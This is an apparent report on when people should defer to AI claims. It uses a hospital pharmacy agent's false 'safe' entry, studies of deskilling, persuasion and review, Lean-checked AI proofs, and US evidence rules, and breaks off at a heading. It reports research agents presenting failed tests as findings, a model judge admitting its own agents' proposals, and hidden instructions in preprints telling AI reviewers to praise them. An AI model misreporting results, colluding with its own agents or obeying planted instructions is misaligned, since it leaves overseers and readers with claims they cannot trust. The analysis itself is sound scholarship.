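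Evidence the agent has not seen can also reverse the case for deferring to it. Suppose that after reading the agent's answer about C and D, the nurse looks at a heart tracing from that morning, which the agent has not seen. The tracing shows a pattern that appears in 60% of patients for whom such a pair is unsafe and in 3% of the others. The pattern therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 20, moving them from about 8 to 1 for "safe" to roughly 5 to 2 for "unsafe". She should hold the drugs back, even though the agent has a far better record than she does. If the agent had already used the tracing, she would have no new evidence and the odds would not change. So she needs to know what evidence the agent used, which a one-line entry leaves out.

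### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange, whose definition of authority came up at the start, adapts the total evidence view to AI. He thinks the familiar objections to preemption get worse when the authority is a machine. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account. A system can also influence what its users see, so that they have trouble noticing when their sources have gone bad, and it does not hesitate or show self-doubt as a person might. And if it returns only an answer, a doctor who gives up her own reasoning has no reasoning left. (That last point fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which will produce reasons on request, whether or not they had anything to do with its answer.)

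His rule is that a user defers by default to a system that has earned the status of an authority, but withholds or reconsiders in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system. If the agent is only 60% accurate on doses for newborns, the nurse's 70% is better, and in a disagreement the odds are 14 to 9 in her favour.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake, such as reading an empty search as proof of safety.
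- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. If a pharmacist who is also right 95% of the time contradicts the agent, their verdicts cancel out, and the nurse's own view tips the balance at 7 to 3.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the heart tracing.

The rule is less clear about the original disagreement over C and D. None of the four situations applies there, because the nurse has only her ordinary judgement and no special evidence, so under the rule she should defer. But Lange defines his view as one in which the system's output is added to the user's own reasons and doesn't replace them, which would leave her at 89%. In practice the rule looks more like preemption with four exceptions. That may be acceptable on a busy ward, where staff won't multiply odds.

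Lange concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities. A system would need to be consistently accurate in its domain, and there would need to be a way to keep checking that accuracy and a way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results. The pharmacy's agent fails at least the last requirement as long as its entries don't include their sources.

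### How a layperson can tell whom to trust

All of this assumes the nurse knows the accuracy figures. Usually she has two sources that contradict each other and cannot check either against her own knowledge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice in this position can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help. Each has some counterpart for an AI system.

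| Kind of evidence | For a human expert | For the pharmacy's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether she can answer her rival's objections | The nurse can ask for reasons, or have a second system attack them |
| Agreement | How many other experts side with her | Other systems are easy to ask, but may share a model or training data |
| Appraisals by other experts | Degrees, licences, references | Test results and approvals, usually for one version |
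| Interests and biases | Who pays her | The developer sells the system and may have run the tests |
| Track record | Past answers that turned out right | Complete logs, if somebody checks the outcomes |

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in deciding whom to believe, because much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot judge whether it is true. She can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign that the first has more expertise. He considers quick and smooth replies a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies quickly and smoothly on nearly every subject, including those it gets wrong, so its fluency is almost no evidence of expertise.

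Agreement between agents can add no evidence, like the word-for-word copies in the pharmacy's record, and Goldman shows that this can happen even without copying. Suppose a second agent endorses the first one's answer 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. It is not a copy, since it disagrees in a fifth of cases, but its endorsement gives the nurse no evidence because 80% divided by 80% is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. She needs a second opinion that is more likely to agree with a true answer than with a false one. A system that searches different sources itself might provide that, but one that only reads the first agent's answer and finds it plausible probably would not.

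Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital could reasonably be just as suspicious of accuracy figures from the company selling the agent, though it would still have to allow that companies may pay for tests mainly when they have a good product.

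Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and he explains how somebody who cannot judge an answer today can still judge it later. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. Some of the agent's claims can be checked in this way, such as a prediction that a patient's potassium will fall by Thursday. One nurse could not check "A + B: safe together" this way, because a danger that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably never show up among her patients. Somebody would have to pool the results from many hospitals before the agent's record on such claims could serve as evidence.

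### Whether an AI system can testify

A more basic objection is that people cannot defer to a machine's output at all. On most definitions, to testify is to say something intending to communicate it, and an intention is a mental state. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) adopts the reasonable working assumption that present AI systems have no genuine mental states. If so, they cannot testify. An epistemic authority is usually understood as somebody who informs others through testimony, so AI systems cannot be authorities either, however accurate they are.

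Functionalists such as Hauswald, who do not require an authority to have beliefs, reply that people already defer to things that give no testimony. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in her sense, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) describes a middle position from Ori Freiman, who proposes a separate category of "technology-based belief". It differs from belief based on testimony because no person is the source, and from belief based on instruments because the content arrives in ordinary language.

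Bell doubts that new definitions help much with the questions people have, such as when to rely on a system or which of two to choose. He suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, as scientists reason from a model, and then checking whether the two are alike in the ways that matter. A good test record supports relying on an agent much as it supports relying on a consultant. A consultant's fear of losing her licence is another reason to rely on her, but an agent has no equivalent. This approach seems the most useful for a hospital because it replaces one large question about minds with several smaller ones that people can investigate.

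Jäger describes accounts on which a person who tells you something also assures you that it is true and accepts responsibility for defending it. If a pharmacist tells the nurse that C and D are safe and a doctor objects, the nurse can refer him to the pharmacist. The agent will also defend its claim if she asks, but it has nothing at stake if the claim is wrong. If she defers to the agent, a person still has to answer for the result, and the hospital would do well to decide beforehand who that is.

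### A track record belongs to the state that earned it

Philosophers have long accepted that authority can lapse. In an example from Zagzebski that Jäger repeats, a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. The patient should stop treating her as an authority, and this is easy to recognize because the advice is outrageous. But an AI agent that has stored a false claim will give bad advice that looks the same as its good advice.

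An agent with memory can also change much faster than a doctor. Suppose the hospital tests the agent on 300 questions about drug pairs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 1%. But the calculation treats the 300 questions as draws from one unchanging source, and that assumption can fail in two ways.

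The questions may be of the wrong kind. If only 2% of the 300 concerned pairs that affect the heart, the agent has answered about six such questions, and six correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. The agent may also have changed. If it consolidated its memory after question 200, only the last 100 answers came from the current state, and they put the limit at about 3%. If it changes its memory every night, no single state ever answers 300 questions unless the hospital stops it from learning while the test runs. (Regulators meet the same difficulty when they approve a system that goes on changing.)

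Earlier results are still useful. Most nightly changes are small, and an agent that has stayed accurate through 100 of them will probably stay accurate through the next one. How likely that is depends on whether accuracy tends to decline gradually or collapse. The customer-service agent's behavior collapsed after 50 safe rounds, when it turned to refunds. No formula can calculate the probability from the 300 answers, because they contain no information about changes that had not happened yet.

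This gives the nurse a reason, unrelated to any single answer, to keep forming her own judgement. If the agent is 95% accurate and she is 70% accurate, they disagree on 32% of questions. If the agent's accuracy fell to 80%, they would disagree on 38%. Chance could easily produce that difference over 100 questions, but over 2,000 the hospital would see about 760 disagreements instead of the expected 640. It would then know that something had changed without checking who was right in each case. If the nurse stops reaching her own conclusions before she reads the agent's, the hospital has no disagreements to count.

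### What people do when a system advises them

Lange expects his account to protect human skill, since experts who must look out for exceptions have to stay mentally involved. The best-known evidence from medicine makes that less certain. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

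The software only highlighted places to look, and the doctors still judged each one, which is close to the arrangement Lange recommends. Yet they seem to have become worse at looking on their own within months. The study was not a randomised trial, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the decline.

Randomised experiments give similar results for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and then take a quiz on it. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. Within that group, engineers who asked the assistant for explanations as they worked scored much better than those who only had it write the code,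 though they may have been keener learners to begin with.

The design of the system also affects whether using it harms learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower in a later exam without the chatbot. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of the students without a chatbot, but their exam scores were about the same.

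People also follow bad advice when they know enough to reject it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI and critically evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases. One group received correct advice from a language model throughout and scored 84.9%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. That error rate is far higher than any hospital would tolerate, so the gap shows that trained doctors are vulnerable to AI errors, but not how much an ordinary system would lower their scores. Together with Goh and colleagues' trial, the result suggests that doctors have trouble telling when to trust AI, rather than simply trusting it too much or too little.

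Coeckelbergh argues that AI can make people's beliefs harder to revise without taking away their freedom to revise them, much as a supermarket's layout influences what shoppers buy. This can be intentional, as with targeted propaganda, or unintentional, as when a recommendation system leaves out opposing voices or when statistics are so easy to get that people stop asking about causes. He bases his argument on an imagined woman with racist beliefs, which explains how the influence might work but not how strong it is.

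In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a person with a cash incentive or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and for a wrong one on others. In both cases, the model persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those who chatted with the model were about 12 percentage points more accurate when it argued for the right answer and about 15 points less accurate when it argued for a wrong one.

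Those human persuaders were ordinary participants. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with professionals. The AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Winning a debate or a donation doesn't show that an AI system is right, so the result is uncomfortable for anyone who judges an agent by its arguments. If people can be moved this easily in either direction, the nurse being convinced by the agent's case for C and D is weak evidence that the drugs are safe.

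AI systems can become less accurate as they become more persuasive. An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The study dealt with politics, where people have few ways to check a claim during a conversation. A nurse can open the case report, if the agent links to it and she has a minute to read it.

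## Proof, experiment and expert review as judges of AI claims

A nurse who opens the case report checks the agent's claim against evidence instead of judging how well the agent argues. Some claims allow a stricter check. A program can check each step of a mathematical proof, a trial can test a prediction, and experts can decide whether a study's conclusions follow from its data.

| Judge | What goes in | What it checks | What comes out | What it cannot settle |
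|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Whether every step follows from the rules and axioms | Accept or reject | Whether the statement is the one people meant, and whether it is new or important |
| Experiment | A prediction and a way to measure it | Whether the results differ from what chance would produce | An estimate with a margin of error | Effects too rare for the sample, and who had the idea |
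| Expert review | A written study, sometimes with data and code | Whether the question, methods and conclusions fit together | A recommendation with reasons | Whether the result is true, since reviewers rarely repeat the work |

To check the claim "A + B: safe together", the hospital would need an experiment or a large set of patient records, and someone competent to interpret them. A proof checker could at most confirm the arithmetic in a dosing rule.

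### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. An author writes the definitions, then the statement, then a proof that can use short commands such as "simplify both sides". Lean expands these commands into a complete argument in a much more basic language. A small program called the kernel accepts that argument only if each step follows from earlier steps, results it has already accepted, or axioms, which are statements assumed true without proof.

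The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. A language model can try a thousand faulty arguments before it finds a sound one, and the kernel should reject every faulty one. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom pairs proofs that people can read with Lean versions that a computer can check.

The largest test so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, there was no paper, only Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib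 is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had asked four questions:

1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent programs compared them and found an exact match.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

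The third and fourth questions guard against tricks as well as mistakes. An author can add any axiom, even the statement he wants to prove, and Lean will accept proofs that use it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT therefore checked that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checkers also worked from an export of the proof that could not run code, in case the source files were malicious, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

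### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The first question is the one a computer can't answer. Suppose somebody at the hospital wants to prove that every dose of a drug between 5 and 10 milligrams is safe, and types both inequality signs the wrong way round:

```lean
theorem dose_is_safe (Safe : Nat → Prop) (dose : Nat)
    (h1 : dose < 5) (h2 : 10 < dose) : Safe dose := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

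In words, if a dose is below 5 and also above 10, it is safe. No number is both, so no dose can meet the assumption. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The command `omega` finds the contradiction, `exfalso` applies the rule, and the kernel accepts the proof. The word "Safe" doesn't affect the proof, which would still go through if the author replaced it with "Deadly" throughout. Staff who saw only "dose_is_safe: verified" would have learned nothing about the drug.

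A simple guard against this error is to ask for at least one example that meets the assumptions. With the signs corrected, 7 would be such an example. But this doesn't catch a statement that is merely weaker than the one people care about.

Something like that may have happened with the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a firm mathematical basis for a theory physicists use to describe particles. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists, and left a committee of five physicists to decide how to release the 1,147-page proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. When the committee published the Lean code, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only "weak existence". This roughly means that a series of approximations has some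 limit, but not necessarily one that behaves as the theory requires. The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit. Woit is a harsh critic who calls the company's claims fraudulent, but readers can check this point themselves by comparing the code with the official text. If he is right, the proof could fail to solve that part of the problem even if it contains no errors.

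A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion, with a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the two and identifies places where the paper claims more than the code proves, including an estimate in a step called Lemma 8.6. It concludes that the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code itself does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The main result therefore probably holds, but a mathematician who builds on the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 would be relying on a claim that Lean never checked.

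### What became of the 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that Lean proofs covered 300 of 719 main results, or 42%.

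The first refutation came a day after release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. The pharmacy needed this kind of cascading withdrawal for its safety claim, and it worked here because somebody knew which papers depended on which. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The difference matters because, if OpenAI caught the error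 itself, that would be a good sign about its checks on the remaining manuscripts.

Confirmation has been slower. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and worries most about the majority that lack a Lean version. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture had already spared him technical difficulties in his own work, though in late November it was still unchecked and he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times.

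An October manuscript reportedly claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis implies that this claim is true, because under the hypothesis all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The proof doesn't show that the October argument is sound, since a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. Mathematicians can now use the result, but they still have to check the October argument before reusing its method.

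Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Scientific American reports that a later result by OpenAI's model Astra was less novel than it first seemed because its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Experts can also find more in a proof than its makers did. In December outside researchers noticed that an OpenAI proof settles a harder problem about the limits of computer circuits than the one the model was given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну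 задачу*.

### What experiments can settle

Most claims about the world can only be tested, not proved, and the tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Scientists check each one with a test that detects 80% of true hypotheses (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of false ones (its false-positive rate). They then repeat the test on the hypotheses that pass.

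| | First test | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses tested | 100 | 80 |
| True hypotheses that test positive | 80 | 64 |
| False hypotheses tested | 900 | 45 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 45 | about 2 |
| Share of positives that are true | 64% | 97% |

After one test, more than a third of the apparent discoveries are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. Repeating the test on these discoveries takes only 125 more tests and removes nearly all the false ones, but the two rounds together miss 36 of the 100 true hypotheses.

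This problem gets worse when hypotheses are easy to generate. If the system adds 9,000 more hypotheses, all false, the first test still finds 80 true ones but also passes 495 false ones, so only 14% of the positives are true. Repeating the test on those positives raises the share to 72%. To get back to 97%, a laboratory would need a third round or a stricter test, and it would have to pay for more than 10,000 tests in total. A system that suggests fewer, better hypotheses may therefore be more useful to the laboratory than one that suggests everything.

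The repeat also has to be independent, for the same reason that copied web pages don't count as separate sources. If nine of the 45 false positives from the original 1,000 hypotheses came from a badly calibrated instrument that the scientists use again, all nine will reappear, and the share of positive results that are true after the repeat will fall from 97% to about 86%. Similarly, an agent that reruns its own faulty analysis code will reproduce its mistake.

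Testing some claims takes more data than anyone is likely to collect on purpose. If drugs A and B together cause a dangerous heart rhythm in one patient in 5,000, a trial needs about 15,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case, and many more to tell whether the drugs caused it. No hospital would run such a trial for one pair of drugs, so the evidence usually comes from pooled patient records, where the effects of other differences between patients can be mistaken for effects of the drugs.

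Experiments also can't settle who made a discovery. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says they do, but not how much of the idea came from Claude. Establishing that requires dated notebooks and a record of what the researchers typed into the conversation. If Claude had the group's findings in front of it, its agreement with them is not independent support, and the case is weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries unaided.

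Mathematics has a similar dispute that no proof checker can resolve. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies the allegation.

### What expert review can settle

Expert review covers what proof and experiment leave out, such as whether a question was worth asking and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. It is also much less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had rerun the process (recounted in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct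 open-ended AI research?*).

The two figures are consistent, though the second sounds far worse. Suppose there are 1,000 papers, each committee accepts 250, and they disagree on 250. Then 125 papers were accepted only by the first committee, 125 only by the second, and 125 by both. So each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted. Most of their agreement is about which papers to reject.

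This randomness favors anyone who can produce papers easily. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one in, and need not mention the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues therefore discount reports that a conference has accepted an AI-written paper. Sutherland has a related complaint about the mathematics release. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it attempted, but he wants it to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

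#### Two AI-made studies and the people who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter form of review. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

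They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their judgement was much weaker. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Yet both started from hypotheses close to the authors' own, dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. The pharmacy's agent made the same unsupported inference when it found no warning about A and B and wrote "safe".

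The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them, so the scores reflect what agents could do in mid-2026, not a fixed limit.

#### How well AI reviewers agree with experts

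The same experiment also tested AI reviewers, because the agents were told to get reviews of their drafts. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. Its final reviews raised many of the experts' main objections, including the hand-picked data, but listed them beside many minor ones. The agents treated all the objections as equally serious and mostly responded by adding caveats. When one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts and others did not, both agents gave too much weight to the favourable one and cited it in their final reports.

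This is encouraging but weak evidence for AI review. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A fair test would also include good papers.

A larger 2023 study by Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared comments instead of verdicts, using several thousand papers. About 31% of GPT-4's comments on papers in Nature journals matched a point raised by a human reviewer, compared with a 29% overlap between two human reviewers. For papers at the conference ICLR, the figures were 39% and 35%. So GPT-4 agreed with a reviewer about as often as another reviewer did. But reviewers matched each other on only about a third of comments, which makes this an easy standard to meet, and the count gives equal weight to a remark about a missing reference and one about a fatal flaw.

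Rules on AI in publishing are firmer for authors than for reviewers. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Conferences differ on the use of AI in reviewing. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI gave papers an additional AI-written review that carried no score and replaced no human reviewer. ICML, a machine-learning conference, offered two policies that year, one that banned the use of language models in reviewing and one that allowed limited use.

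### When claims arrive faster than people can check them

Proof, experiment and expert review all take people's time, and AI systems can now produce claims much faster than people can read them. If 100 claims arrive each month and experts can check 80, then after a year 240 are waiting, and a new claim has to wait three months. If the experts speed up to keep pace, each claim gets a fifth less attention. They can also choose which claims to check, as Buzzard did, but sorting takes time too. One mathematician found it overwhelming just to go through the October release's list of summaries, which was about 40 pages long.

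As a rough illustration, if an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 419 main results without a Lean proof, one person would need about 16 years, without holidays, to check them all. The 300 with Lean proofs would take much less time, but somebody still has to read each formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they match the intended result. At half a day each, that would take 150 working days, compared with 3,000 to check the written proofs at two weeks each.

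Dozens of people checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in a day, partly because its statement was already in Mathlib and nobody had to vet it again. Most new research doesn't start with a statement that has already been vetted.

The evidence of strain outside mathematics is less direct. NeurIPS received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025. Much of that growth reflects the field's popularity, and some of it came before language models could write papers. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, citing a flood of AI-written ones. The following month Nature reported an estimate by the company Pangram that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. The figure is uncertain because it comes from software that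 classifies reviews by their wording, but if it is even roughly right, AI was already doing a sizable share of the reviewing before anyone had decided that it should.

#### Whether AI should do the checking

One argument for using AI checkers is that they reduce the number of claims people need to examine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and an AI checker flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. People then need to examine 135 claims instead of 1,000, and ten of the 865 that pass, or about 1%, are false. AI checkers can also notice things that tired reviewers miss. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen's team report that OpenAI's own model shared their concern about Lemma 8.6.

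But the checker may share the author's blind spots. If it flags only half the false claims because it accepts the same bad arguments, 50 false claims pass and the error rate among accepted claims rises to about 5.5%. The checker's output would not show this, and people would have fewer claims to examine, 95 instead of 135. One of the model judges that controlled what entered a shared memory had this weakness and admitted everything its own agents proposed.

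Authors can also try to manipulate AI checkers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favourably. Checkers can wrongly reject correct results too. Information Age reports that when Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, the response described it as "a serious hallucination". That verdict may or may not be right, and an expert would still have to spend time checking it, which the AI checker was meant to avoid.

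Marchal and colleagues list among the risks of AI agents that critical review by people could become obsolete. Better checkers would not prevent the resulting loss of understanding. Reviewers learn a subject partly by looking for mistakes in it, and fields need people who understand their results as well as rely on them. Alpöge said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If several independent programs have accepted a proof, the wait adds little assurance that the theorem is true, but it gives people time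 to work out why it is true.

Claims that no kernel can check usually need both human and AI review, because people can't read everything and nobody knows the AI checker's error rate. People can measure that rate by examining a random sample of the claims the checker accepts. In a sample of 100, they should expect about one false claim if the checker catches 90% of them, and five or six if it catches half. The sample has to include claims that look correct, because if the pharmacist had examined only the entries the software flagged, she would never have opened "A + B: safe together".

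## Courts, regulators and developers as deciders

The patient who developed a dangerous heart rhythm in June might sue the hospital. A judge and jury would then have to deal with the agent's claim on a fixed timetable, even if scientists had not settled it. If the hospital offered the entry "A + B: safe together" as evidence that the drugs did not cause the harm, the judge would decide whether the jury could hear it, and the jury would decide how much to believe. The verdict would settle who pays, but it would bind only the patient and the hospital, so another jury could reach the opposite conclusion about the same two drugs.

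### What a US court asks of an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Judges often test this at a hearing without the jury, called a Daubert hearing after a 1993 Supreme Court case.

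Judges disagree about how closely to examine an expert's evidence before letting a jury hear it. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on experts who linked acetaminophen in pregnancy to autism and attention disorders. The court tried to restrain overzealous judges and told them to find a middle ground, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*. The appeals courts are also split over experts whose opinions have little factual support. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*, two always leave such weaknesses to the jury, while five require the judge to find first that the expert has a sufficient basis. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the split in May 2026. An expert whose opinion about A and B rested on one unmonitored patient might therefore be allowed to testify in one part of the country but not in another.

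### The proposed rule for AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not apply if the hospital prints the entry and has a technician read it out. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that his committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, saw a gap here. When an expert relies on AI, the judge can examine the AI's reliability, but a person who only "pressed the button" can't explain how the system works. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) lists the usual requirements for such output today as relevance and authenticity, meaning that it is what the party says it is. A printout of the pharmacy's record meets both requirements even if every entry in it is false.

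The committee responded with Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under that draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same opinion from a human witness would. The committee's May 2026 revision covers "artificial intelligence" instead and requires the party offering the evidence to notify the other side in advance. An expert must ordinarily also explain to the judge how the system produced the result reliably. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

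Under the draft notes to the rule, judges should ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The pharmacy would struggle to answer, because an agent that had compressed its notes to one line in April could not show what information it had when it drafted the patient's order. If a machine has "developed the ability to program itself" so that nobody can explain its results, the draft notes say a judge should usually find the process unreliable, though studies showing a low error rate could change that. For an agent with memory, those studies would have to cover the state of its memory when it produced the claim.

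#### Objections, and where the proposal stands

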